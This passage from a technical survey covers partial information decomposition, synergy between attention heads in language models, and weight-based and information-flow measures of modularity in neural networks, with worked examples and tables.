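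Now let the sources be the three exclusive-or bits and let the target be all three together. The first bit is available from source 1, or from sources 2 and 3 together, so it belongs under {1}{23}. The second bit belongs under {2}{13} and the third under {3}{12}. These components add up to 3 bits, but the target has an entropy of only 2 bits.

Matthias and colleagues use this example to strengthen a 2014 result by Rauh and colleagues. They prove that for every number of sources n ≥ 3, no PID can meet all of the following requirements for every discrete distribution:

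- Non-negativity: no component is less than zero.
- Independent identity, as defined above.
- Re-encoding invariance: relabelling the values of a source or the target one-to-one changes no component.

This definition of a PID also requires the components to add up to the correct mutual information for every group of sources. In the exclusive-or example, each of the three sources gives 1 bit about a 2-bit target. These amounts total 3 bits, so if no component is negative, some pair of sources must have positive redundancy. But the two sources in any pair are independent and together determine the whole target, so the target is a relabelling of that pair. Independent identity and re-encoding invariance therefore require zero redundancy for every pair, which is a contradiction.

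A further theorem in the paper applies even to two sources. It replaces independent identity with a chain rule, under which redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about one part plus redundancy about the other once the first is known. The total can depend on which part is taken first. For a target made up of S₁ and the exclusive-or of S₁ and S₂, taking S₁ first gives zero redundancy at both steps. Taking the exclusive-or first gives zero and then 1 bit, because each source determines S₁ once the exclusive-or is known.

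No measure can satisfy all the requirements in either theorem, though any two are compatible. I_min violates independent identity and the chain rule, and shared exclusions violates non-negativity. Matthias and colleagues regard re-encoding invariance as the hardest requirement to abandon, since uncertainty shouldn't depend on the names of the outcomes.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the labels themselves are inadequate. Suppose a target has three bits, and each bit can be recovered from one of three sources alone or from the other two together. If the bits are independent, the total information is 3 bits. If one bit is the exclusive-or of the other two, the total is 2 bits. The components have the same labels and sizes in both cases, so no formula that uses only those components can recover the total.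 A PID can still make its components sum to the total, but only by giving some component a value that doesn't match what its label describes.

For three variables with no outside target, Lyu and colleagues correct the sum by treating the three exclusive-or components as linked and subtracting one of them, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits. They measure what all three variables share with the Gács–Körner common information. They have no similar correction for larger systems. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) describes Rauh's related explanation that the example has one bit of redundant information that isn't shared and so belongs to no single component.

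These theorems rule out a decomposition that works for every distribution, but one might still work for a restricted class of data, such as data with little synergy.

### Ruthenis's hierarchy of abstractions

Thane Ruthenis arrived at a similar decomposition in 2025 from a different problem, how to learn a compact model of the world with abstract concepts at the top and details at the bottom. His essay *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* begins with variables that have no synergy and proposes the following steps:

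1. For every subset of the variables, define a new variable that contains everything all members of the subset share.
2. Whenever one subset lies inside another, remove from the smaller subset's variable whatever the larger subset's variable already contains.
3. Delete any variable that has no information left.
4. Arrange the remaining variables in a hierarchy, with those for larger subsets above those for the smaller subsets inside them.

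For the three-token texts, the full set of tokens gives the topic. Each pair also shares the topic, but nothing else is left once the topic is removed, so the pairs' variables disappear. Each single token keeps its identity bit. This matches the perfect condensation, and a commenter pointed out the resemblance between the two theories.

Ruthenis calls the remaining variables abstraction factors and warns that a factor may mean little by itself. For example, an identity bit determines the word only in combination with the topic. One has to combine a factor with those above it to get a meaningful object.

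To include synergy, Ruthenis adds a step at the start. For every subset of the original variables, one finds a new variable that gives as much information as possible about the whole subset but none about any smaller part of it. The remaining steps then run on the original and synergistic variables together. For two independent bits, the synergistic variable is their exclusive-or. No two of these three variables share information, so the procedure keeps them all and uses 3 bits to describe 2 bits of data.

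Ruthenis acknowledges this problem. He suggests that synergistic variables may describe the model of the system instead of a particular observation. If so, there would be more than 2 bits to account for. He calls the argument recent and possibly flawed, and it doesn't yet provide a way to count the bits.

The additional step also doesn't always have a unique answer. Suppose two independent variables are each 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Their sum modulo 3 gives 1.58 bits about the pair and nothing about either variable alone, and so does their difference modulo 3. Such a variable can't give more than 1.58 bits, so either the sum or the difference could serve as the synergistic variable, even though the sum and difference are independent of each other.

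PID yields amounts of information, so results about it can't determine which variable to choose. Ruthenis acknowledges that PID "does not define any variables". A commenter made the same objection to a well-known measure of unique information, which estimates the amount of unique information without producing a variable that contains it. Mutual information had the same limitation in the search for natural latents. PID can subtract an overlap from a sum, but building a hierarchy of concepts requires a function of the data at every node.

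Another commenter suggested either ignoring synergy and accepting an approximate result, as condensation does, or adding a causal link so that the model computes the exclusive-or from the other two bits. The link restores the 2-bit total, but someone has to choose which of the three bits the model computes. Ruthenis doubted that a theory could ignore synergy, because he considers it a major feature of reality.

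Ruthenis's main example is a dog. One cannot identify a dog from any single atom, but one can from its skull or a strand of its DNA. He proposes that "dog" is information shared by several such features, each of which is a synergistic combination of smaller parts. This is a plausible account of concepts that one can recognize from many clues, but the procedure has to examine every subset of the variables, which he concedes is computationally intractable.

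### Synergy between attention heads

Full decompositions of language models are equally impractical, so researchers have mostly measured synergy between pairs of units. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and experts (subnetworks that the model activates selectively) in DeepSeek V2 Lite. The models wrote 100-token responses to prompts from six categories, including grammar correction and social reasoning. At each token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector.

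Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then used integrated information decomposition, which extends PID to changes over time. It divides the information that two heads' current values give about their next values into 16 components. The synergy score is the information that the pair holds jointly at both times, and the redundancy score is the information that both heads hold separately at both times. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

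Heads or experts in the middle layers ranked as relatively synergistic in all the model families, and those in early and late layers ranked as relatively redundant. This pattern was absent in Pythia-1B at the start of training and emerged gradually. The network of redundant connections was more modular, while the network of synergistic connections had shorter paths between heads.

Interventions gave some evidence that the ranking matters for performance. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.

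The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half its heads, with five runs per condition. Under reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the runs. There was no significant difference under supervised training.

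These experiments show that the ranking identifies important heads, but they are weaker evidence that synergy makes the heads important. The synergistic heads lie mostly in the middle layers and the redundant ones elsewhere, so the effects could come from depth rather than synergy. Comparing heads with high and low synergy within the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

The scores have other limitations:

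- A difference in ranks shows which heads are more synergistic than others, not whether a head has more synergy than redundancy. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the scores themselves, which avoids this problem.
- The length of a head's output ignores its direction. A head could write "cat" or "hammer" into the network with vectors of equal length, and the measurement would miss the difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.
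- The paper defines redundancy by I_min. If two heads ignore each other and each just repeats its own last value, their next values are a copy of two independent sources, for which I_min reports synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the measure as minimum mutual information instead, which has the same defect in this case. The division into 16 components complicates the effect on the final score, but a positive score doesn't by itself prove that two heads interact.

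Measuring only pairs can also miss synergy among larger groups. If an output is the exclusive-or of three independent bits, any two of them give no information about it. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs but 487,344 triples.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined triples in the first layers of GPT-2, BERT and a third model. Every triple it computed had less joint information than expected from its pairs, which indicates redundancy. This agrees with the finding that early layers are redundant, but the paper didn't test the middle layers. The measure gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so a triple that is redundant on balance may still contain some synergy.

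A smaller experiment is easier to interpret because its designer built the interactions into the task. *Semantic Interaction Information Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) had recurrent networks infer hidden variables whose effects on the observations combined in a way modelled on exclusive-or. It compared the networks with two ideal observers, one that updated its beliefs about the variables jointly and one that treated each variable separately.

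With two hidden variables, a fully trained network matched the joint observer. A network with fixed random recurrent connections, in which only the output layer was trained, matched the less accurate separate observer. Poor memory doesn't explain this second network's errors, because it performed optimally with only one hidden variable. Like the separate observer, it was sometimes confident in a wrong answer.

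### What single-unit tests miss

Synergy and redundancy make tests of single units misleading in opposite ways. For example, if a network's output is one bit, two units are synergistic when they hold independent bits whose exclusive-or is the output, and redundant when each holds a copy of the output.

| What the two units hold | Bits about the output from reading one unit | Bits lost by removing one unit |
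|---|---|---|
| Independent bits whose exclusive-or is the output | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies of the output | 1 | 0 |

When the output is the exclusive-or of the units, reading them one at a time reveals nothing about the output, but removing them one at a time makes each seem responsible for all of it. When the units are copies of each other, each looks sufficient when read and unnecessary when removed. Researchers therefore have to test the units together as well as separately to tell what they do.

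Synergy between units also depends on the choice of units. If a later unit computes the exclusive-or of two earlier bits, that unit alone determines the output. But no threshold on a weighted sum of the two bits can separate the cases where they match from those where they differ. A search for a single direction in the earlier layer's activations would therefore miss the exclusive-or, even though the layer contains all the information needed to compute it.

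## Measuring modularity from connections and unit behaviour

A large network has far too many groups of units to test one by one, so researchers usually start by partitioning the units into candidate modules and scoring the partition. Some scores use only the network's connections, while others use recordings of how its units behave.

### Scoring a partition

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units, u₁ and u₂. Connections of weight 4 run from x₁ to u₁ and from x₂ to u₂, and a connection of weight 1 runs from x₂ to u₁. As a graph, the network has four nodes and three edges, with a total weight of 9. The obvious partition puts x₁ with u₁ and x₂ with u₂.

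Newman's Q, a standard score from network science, compares the weight inside modules with the amount expected by chance:

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²).

The sum runs over the modules, where e_c is the share of all edge weight inside module c, and a_c is the share of all edge ends, counted by weight, that belong to the module's nodes. If every edge were cut in half and the halves were joined at random, about a_c² of the total edge weight would fall inside the module. In the example, each module has 4/9 of the weight and half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (4/9 − 1/4) = 0.39.

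The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much of each module's weight leads outside:

n-cut = Σ (weight of edges leaving module c) / (weight of all edge ends in module c).

Here the edge of weight 1 connects the two modules, and the weights of the edge ends in each module add up to 9, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 ≈ 0.22, where lower is better.

| Partition | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁, u₁} and {x₂, u₂} | 0.39 | 0.22 |
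| {x₁} and {u₁, x₂, u₂} | −0.10 | 1.29 |
| {x₁, x₂} and {u₁, u₂} | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| Everything in one module | 0 | 0 |

Q is zero when the whole network is one module, because every edge would then fall inside the module by chance too. The n-cut doesn't correct for chance in this way, so its users have to fix the number of modules, k, beforehand. Suppose we pick a module at random, then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that this edge leads out of the module, which is 0.11 for the best partition above.

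Finding the best partition under either score is infeasible for large graphs, so researchers approximate it. Spectral clustering uses the edge weights to compute a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, whose first eigenvectors assign similar numbers to strongly linked nodes. In the example, the first eigenvector assigns the same number to every node, and the second assigns 1 to x₁, 0.8 to u₁, −0.8 to x₂ and −1 to u₂. Grouping the nodes by sign gives the best partition, with x₁ and u₁ in one module and x₂ and u₂ in the other. For k modules, each node gets k numbers, one from each of the first k eigenvectors, and k-means groups the nodes using these numbers as coordinates.

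### Clusters in trained weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied this method to image classifiers, using the absolute values of the weights as edge weights and usually 12 clusters. Because a few large weights can make any graph look clustered, they also shuffled the weights within each layer as a control, which keeps the weights' distribution but destroys their arrangement.

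Trained networks usually had a lower n-cut than untrained ones. Fully connected networks also reliably scored lower than 98% of their shuffled versions, unless training included an L1 or L2 penalty. Large models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, scored lower than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. A mid-sized network for CIFAR-10 typically scored lower than its shuffled versions only after training with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, followed by pruning, which deletes small weights.

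These differences are reliable but small. Filan and colleagues trained ten pruned digit classifiers with dropout and divided each into 10 clusters. The average n-cut was 6.69, compared with 7.42 after shuffling, and all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffles. But about 67% of the weight at a typical cluster's neurons led to other clusters, compared with 74% after shuffling.

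One experiment tested whether clusters come from separate computations by training networks on pairs of digit images side by side. In one version, the network had to give the last digit of the two digits' sum, so it could process each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. Networks trained on the addition task were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, as predicted, but their n-cuts were no lower.

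A very low n-cut can also be misleading. In networks trained with an L2 penalty, it sometimes fell almost to zero because a few neurons were nearly disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks because the score no longer described most of the network.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph leaves out the data and the biases, which are the constants that units add to their inputs. Suppose u₁ outputs max(0, 4x₁ + x₂ + b), where b is its bias and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent fair bits.

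| Bias b | Output for (x₁, x₂) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Bits that u₁ holds about x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 1 |
| −4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.31 |
| −5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With a bias of 0, the output identifies both inputs. With −4, it shows only whether both inputs are 1. With −5, the unit never activates and nothing passes from one module to the other. Q is 0.39 and the n-cut is 0.22 in all three cases.

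The score can also change while the computation stays the same. If u₁ fed a later unit, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would change the edge weights, and usually the score, but not the function the network computes.

### Grouping units by what they do

A unit's function can mean what it responds to or what it affects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording, in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream, and compared four ways of measuring how similar two units are:

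| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Joint variation | Whether the units' activations vary together across inputs | Whether one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other's activation |
| Sensitivity | Whether the same input pixels affect both units | Whether both units affect the same outputs |

Each of the four measures had a normalised and an unnormalised version, making eight in total. They used the similarities as edge weights and searched for the partition of each layer with the highest Q. They applied this method to 249 digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained with different penalties and amounts of dropout.

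They had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. Measures within each family usually agreed about which units belonged together, but upstream and downstream measures agreed very little. This can happen if, for example, two units respond to the same pen stroke but one raises the score for 1 and the other raises the score for 7. Upstream measures would group these units, but a measure based on their effects on the outputs would separate them.

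Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks, so it is weak evidence that training produced modules.

Grouping similar units also risks separating units that work together. For example, the covariance measure finds no link between two independent bits whose exclusive-or determines the output. The loss-based downstream measure can detect the link, because changing one bit reverses the effect of the other. Lange and colleagues also caution that Q's chance baseline is based on random connections between nodes, and may not be right for similarities between units.

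### Testing whether a cluster matters

Another approach takes a partition as given and tests each cluster. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) proposed two tests. A cluster is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features. The paper compared each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

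For importance, they tested whether an unusual number of clusters scored high and whether the average cluster did. In networks for CIFAR-10, an unusual number of the clusters derived from the weights were important. But the average cluster scored only 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means equal to random groups, so removing it typically did less damage than removing random neurons. For one ImageNet model, the average was 1.21.

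Hod and colleagues tested a cluster's coherence by generating an image that activated the whole cluster as strongly as possible. Clusters generally responded more strongly to their images than random groups of neurons did to theirs. But the damage from removing a cluster was no more concentrated in particular classes than the damage from removing random neurons, and it was often less concentrated. The clusters therefore seem to process visual features that many classes share, such as textures or shapes, rather than whole classes.

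Hod and colleagues recommend using the tests to find clusters worth closer study, since neither test identifies what a cluster does. The importance test can also miss duplicates, as removing single units can.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

Béna and Goodman, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, controlled the wiring of networks to test when functional specialization would match it. They built each network from two halves of 100 recurrent neurons, and each half saw its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each half could therefore specialize in its own digit and send the other half only one bit, the digit's parity.

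If a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves is present, and each half is fully connected internally, then

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p).

Q runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when no connections cross between the halves. The researchers trained networks at many values of p and measured specialization in three ways:

- Retraining: freeze the network, retrain only the output connections from a bottleneck of five neurons in each half, and test how well that half can name each digit.
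- Weight masks: find the 5% of weights that best name one digit, and count how many lie in each half.
- Correlation: hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and measure how similar a half's activity remains.

Each half's specialization score is the result for its own digit minus the result for the other half's digit, divided by the sum of the two. A fully specialized half scores 1, and a half with equal results for both digits scores 0.

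All three measures rose as the wiring became more separate, but mostly when the separation was nearly complete. The retraining and correlation measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible cross-connections in each direction were present. The weight-mask measure rose earlier but stayed low until Q was about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, with about 18% of the possible cross-connections present, the halves showed little or no specialization.

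The threshold might be lower in other tasks. Béna and Goodman note that one bit is very little to communicate, which could explain why the wiring had to be so sparse. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can have a fairly high Q with almost no division of labour.

### Training networks to be modular

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to produce modules that people could study separately. They define clusterability for a weight matrix as

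C = (sum of squared weights inside modules) / (sum of all squared weights).

The four-node example has C = 32/33 ≈ 0.97 under its best partition, even though 11% of its weight is on connections between modules, because squaring the weights makes weak connections count for less. Golechha and colleagues rejected Q because its usual form treats connections as present or absent, and they wanted to penalize large weights more than small ones. Like the n-cut, C is hard to interpret without the number of modules, because it averages 1/k for k equal modules chosen at random.

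Ordinary networks scored barely above chance. With two clusters, C was about 0.6 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results before the researchers added C to its training objective:

| Clusters | Chance | Before | After two passes of training for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

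The values below chance must come partly from the search for clusters. Random partitions average 1/k, so some partition always reaches at least that value. The spectral algorithm wasn't maximizing C and did not find such a partition, so better clusters may exist than those measured in the "before" column.

These results are compatible with the finding by Filan and colleagues that trained networks are clusterable, because the two studies use different baselines. Filan and colleagues showed that trained weights are more clustered than shuffled ones, while Golechha and colleagues showed that far too much weight crosses between clusters for anyone to study them in isolation. The classifiers with 67% of their weight leading outside their clusters illustrate how these can both be true.

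In most of their experiments, Golechha and colleagues divided the neurons arbitrarily into four equal blocks and let the network adapt to the division during training. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate blocks. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, they measured the circuit for each class, which is the set of connections left after pruning those that didn't contribute. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's. By their count, connections between modules made up less than 0.4% of the parameters, so removing them can't account for the difference.

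The modules did not become more specialized, however. One block of the modular CIFAR-10 classifier was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but the ordinary network also had blocks that specialized in particular classes. In a Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version had blocks that specialized in particular kinds of question, and the modular version performed worse. For GPT-2, the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same chart, so it is unclear from the chart how the modules divided the work.

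Smaller circuits make a network easier to search, but people still have to work out what each module does. In the language models, the researchers separated only the matrices of the feed-forward layers, so the attention layers could still carry information between modules. They also suggest that modules might specialize in subtasks finer or broader than the ones they tested.

Filan and colleagues tried a penalty based on the graph's eigenvalues, with mixed results. In pruned networks, it lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, below the 6.31 of shuffled versions, and test accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. Without pruning, the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling the weights lowered it further, to 8.14. In that case, the penalty changed the sizes of the weights more than it arranged them into modules.

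### Transformers and mixtures of experts

Partitions of neurons can miss modules that lie along directions in the activations that don't match single neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares ways of separating syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL. Grouping single neurons gave a top score of 0.33 on one measure of separation. Rotating the activations first raised it to 0.85, and allowing any invertible linear map raised it to 0.94. A second measure rose from 0.16 to about 0.66 with either method.

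The test sentences came from a different dataset than the training sentences, so overfitting is a less likely explanation. However, the researchers chose the distinction between syntax and meaning and trained the maps to find it. The result shows that a layer can contain separable subspaces for a known distinction, but not how to discover unknown distinctions.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measures which parts of a model contribute to different tasks and how much these parts overlap. In six large models, tasks from the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, shared more parts than tasks from different domains, with effect sizes of at least 0.68 standard deviations. In GPT-2-small, which fails most of the tasks outside language, the effect was 0.37, and it fell to 0.17 without the language tasks.

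The comparison with GPT-2-small makes it less likely that the overlap comes only from similar wording within a domain, since both kinds of model process the same texts. It can't separate the effect of ability from that of size, because GPT-2-small is also hundreds of times smaller.

Mixture-of-experts models have a built-in partition, because each token activates only some of their subnetworks. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) registered its tests in advance, then disabled six families of experts in one such model, Command A+. Only the family for Arabic was a selective module on an independent set of texts and under a conservative statistical threshold. For the other five, the result changed with the texts, the metric or the statistical treatment.

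That result concerns a single model, but it gives reason to doubt claims that rest on one measure. For instance, *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ten distinct groups of units that activate together in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It evaluates them by the objective its algorithm optimizes and by a new metric it introduces. This evaluation is weak evidence that another measure would confirm the groups.

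### Modular wiring and description length

*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) connects modularity directly with description length. Neurons in a spiking network communicate by brief pulses, and one can treat the network's activity as a walk from each neuron to the neurons it excites. The map equation gives the average number of bits per step needed to describe such a walk. As in the town with eight districts, a step within a module needs only a local name, while a step into another module takes extra bits.

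The researchers divided each network into modules with fixed roles, including one for each possible action. They compared three kinds of wiring on CartPole, where the network must balance a pole on a moving cart. Partly separate networks started with few connections between modules. Sealed networks had none, apart from those of the module that receives the input. The third kind used a learning rule that changes connections to shorten the description of the walk. Each cell gives bits per step, then the average score during training.

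| Neuron model | Partly separate | Sealed | Trained to shorten the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (no spikes) | 6.00; 336 | 4.34; 388 | 4.54; 357 |
| Branching | 7.06; 117 | 6.75; 201 | 6.69; 204 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7.05; 103 | 6.74; 196 | 6.42; 168 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 7.74; 194 | 7.66; 271 | 7.44; 276 |

Sealed networks had shorter codes than partly separate ones with every neuron model, although they weren't trained to shorten the code. This is partly expected, because the map equation adds bits for crossings between modules and sealing removes most of those crossings. A shorter code also didn't always mean better performance. With quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, the learning rule produced the shortest code, but the sealed networks scored higher.

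The best amount of separation also depended on the task. When Ramavarapu and colleagues used such modules in a larger learning system, having no connections between action modules worked best for CartPole and another task, while a connection probability of 2.5% worked best for a simulated moon landing.

The CartPole networks also had two modules for holding internal state, and tests on them show how much the result of removing something depends on how it is done. In sealed networks, cutting the connections out of these modules changed nothing, since none led to the action modules. Removing the modules entirely lowered the score of the flow networks by a median of 254 points, because the input module's signals, some of which had gone to the two modules, now all went to the action modules. The two modules were separate in the wiring, but they contributed to the task only by absorbing signals.

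### Do the measures agree?

Different measures of modularity can agree for reasons that have little to do with separate functions. Dropout made the weights more clusterable in the fully connected networks of Filan and colleagues, and it raised Q more than any weight penalty did in those of Lange and colleagues. Lange and colleagues attribute the rise to units becoming near-duplicates, so that if dropout switches one off, another can replace it. By the central claim, such duplication makes a representation worse, yet the representation scores as more modular on both kinds of measure.

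Similar scores also don't imply similar modules. Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference in importance or coherence between clusters derived from weights and clusters derived from activations, but they compared the clusters' scores, not which neurons the clusters contained. When Lange and colleagues compared which neurons were grouped together, the modules found with upstream measures mostly differed from those found with downstream measures.

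The three measures agree most clearly on Béna and Goodman's networks, where the designers gave each half its own digit, so all three tested the same known division. A trained language model usually has no such assignment. These scores also don't count the bits that pass between its candidate modules, which more recent information-flow measures are meant to do.

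## Measuring modularity by the information modules exchange

A module is supposed to exchange little information with the rest of the network, so the most direct score would count the bits that pass between modules. An informal proposal from 2022 set out four requirements for such a score:

- It applies to a particular partition, and a network is as modular as its best partition.
- It gives sensible results in extreme cases. Modules that exchange nothing are perfectly modular, and a network in which every pair of parts exchanges the same amount isn't modular at all.
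- It allows for hierarchy, since a module can contain smaller modules, as an organ contains cells.
- It depends on the flow of information and not on the architecture. A connection into a unit that never activates should count for nothing, which rules out scores based only on weights.

Counting the numbers that pass along a connection isn't enough to measure the information modules exchange. If a unit responds only to whether its incoming signal is above zero, it receives at most one bit, however many digits the signal has. It receives 1 bit if the signal is above zero for half of the inputs, and 0.47 bits if the signal is above zero for nine inputs in ten.

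### Shared bits are not exchanged bits

Mutual information is the obvious candidate for measuring modularity, and it works in some systems. In *On a Quantitative Measure for Modularity Based on Information Theory*, Polani, Dauscher and Uthmann applied it to four binary variables that form two pairs. At each step, a variable becomes 1 with a probability equal to a weighted average of all four current values. Weights between the pairs are c times as large as weights within them. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations for different values of c and measured the mutual information between the pairs once the system had settled.

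The pairs shared no information when c was 0 and about 1 bit when c was 1, because nearly every run then ended with all four variables equal. When the variables were partitioned wrongly, with one from each pair on each side, the two sides shared almost 2 bits when c was small. The measure could therefore be used to identify the right partition without access to the weights.

This works because nothing outside the pairs influences both of them. In a neural network, however, most candidate modules depend on the same input. A network might count the ducks in an image with one set of units and the shadows with another, completely separate set. Ducks cast many of the shadows, so the two counts are correlated. To simplify, suppose each set outputs only whether it detects anything. Half of the images contain a duck, and shadows appear in 90% of the images with ducks and 10% of the others. The two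 outputs then have 0.53 bits of mutual information, although no signal passes between the sets.

Conditioning on the common input A to remove its effect makes the mutual information I(B; C | A) zero for every pair of modules B and C in an ordinary network, even pairs that exchange a great deal of information. Such a network is deterministic, so once A is known, neither B nor C has any uncertainty left. For example, if A is the number 345,789, B might divide it by three to get 115,263, and C might add this result to A to get 461,052. C uses B's result, but I(B; C | A) is still zero because A determines both values.

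The difficulty, as with natural latents and condensation, is that mutual information ignores the work an inference takes.

### Setting one module and recording the other

The 2022 proposal uses intervention instead of observation. One runs the network on a dataset and records how often module B takes each value. One then runs it again, setting B to values drawn with those frequencies regardless of the input, and records how module C responds. If C's response depends on the value imposed on B, information passes from B to C.

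Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already defined a measure of this kind. Write P(c | do(b)) for the probability that C takes the value c when someone sets B to b. The information flow from B to C is

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [P(c | do(b)) / P*(c)],

where the sum runs over b and c, and

P*(c) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b))

is how often C takes the value c across all the interventions. This is ordinary mutual information, but calculated from the experiment in which B's values no longer depend on the input.

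Let A be a fair input bit, and let B and C each copy it. In normal operation B and C always match, so they have 1 bit of mutual information. But if we set B to 0 or 1, C still copies A and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. P(c | do(b)) and P*(c) are both 1/2, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero and the flow is zero. If C instead copies B, all three bits still match in normal operation, so observation alone can't distinguish this network from the first. But setting B now determines C, so P(c | do(b)) is 1 for the matching value and the flow is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit.

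The formula in the 2022 proposal divides by C's normal frequency P(c), whereas Ay and Polani's divides by P*(c). The two agree if the interventions leave C's overall frequencies unchanged, as they do here. Otherwise the 2022 version is larger by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P* and P. If an intervention produces a value of C that never occurs normally, the 2022 version divides by zero and the result is infinite, a problem Ay and Polani's version avoids.

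Their measure can also miss a dependence. Let B copy A again, but let C be the exclusive-or of A and B, so that C is always 0 in normal operation. If we set B at random, C is 1 half of the time whichever value B takes, so the measured flow from B to C is zero. But C does depend on B, because it could not stay at 0 without B's signal.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use exclusive-or to criticize Ay and Polani's measure. Their alternative cuts the connection from B to C, leaves B itself alone, and feeds the open end with values of B drawn at random. They compare this to distributing a fixed number of vaccines at random instead of giving them to the people who asked. The strength of the connection is the average, over normal operation, of

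log₂ [P(c | a, b) / Σ P(b′) P(c | a, b′)],

where the sum runs over the possible values b′ of the random signal. In a deterministic network the numerator is always 1. The strength is therefore the average of −log₂ of the probability that C would keep its value if B's signal came from a randomly chosen input.

| What C does, when B copies A | I(B; C) | I(B; C \| A) | Flow from setting B | Strength from cutting B → C |
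|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last column agrees with the wiring in all three rows. Holding A fixed during the intervention wouldn't correct Ay and Polani's measure in the third row, because their formula then draws B's values from those that occur with that value of A, and there is only one.

Ay and Polani compare interventions to tracing the flow of a river with dye, but they point out that amounts of information don't add up the way amounts of water do. Suppose W is a fair bit, X and Y both copy W, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y. Setting W never changes Z, so the flow from W to Z is zero. Holding Y fixed blocks one of the two routes from W to Z, but it increases the flow to 1 bit, because Z then changes with W.

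### Searching for the best partition

To score a whole network, the 2022 proposal starts with partitions into two modules. It measures the exchange for each partition, averages the results, and takes the partition with the least exchange as the network's modules. The modularity score is the average exchange divided by the minimum, so a high score means that the modules in the best partition exchange much less information than those in a typical one.

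The small network from the discussion of weights illustrates the calculation. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent fair bits, u₂ outputs x₂, and u₁ outputs max(0, 4x₁ + x₂ + b), where b is now the unit's bias. The table gives the exchange in bits, summed over both directions, for each of the three even splits.

| Partition | b = 0 | b = −4 | b = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁, u₁} and {x₂, u₂} | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
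| {x₁, x₂} and {u₁, u₂} | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| {x₁, u₂} and {u₁, x₂} | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average ÷ minimum | 1.67 | 2.33 | Infinite |

When b is −4, u₁ activates only if both inputs are 1. The state of the module {x₁, u₁} therefore reveals x₂ whenever x₁ is 1, which is half of the time, so the module receives 0.5 bits. Newman's Q was 0.39 for all three biases, whereas the information-based score rises as less information passes between modules.

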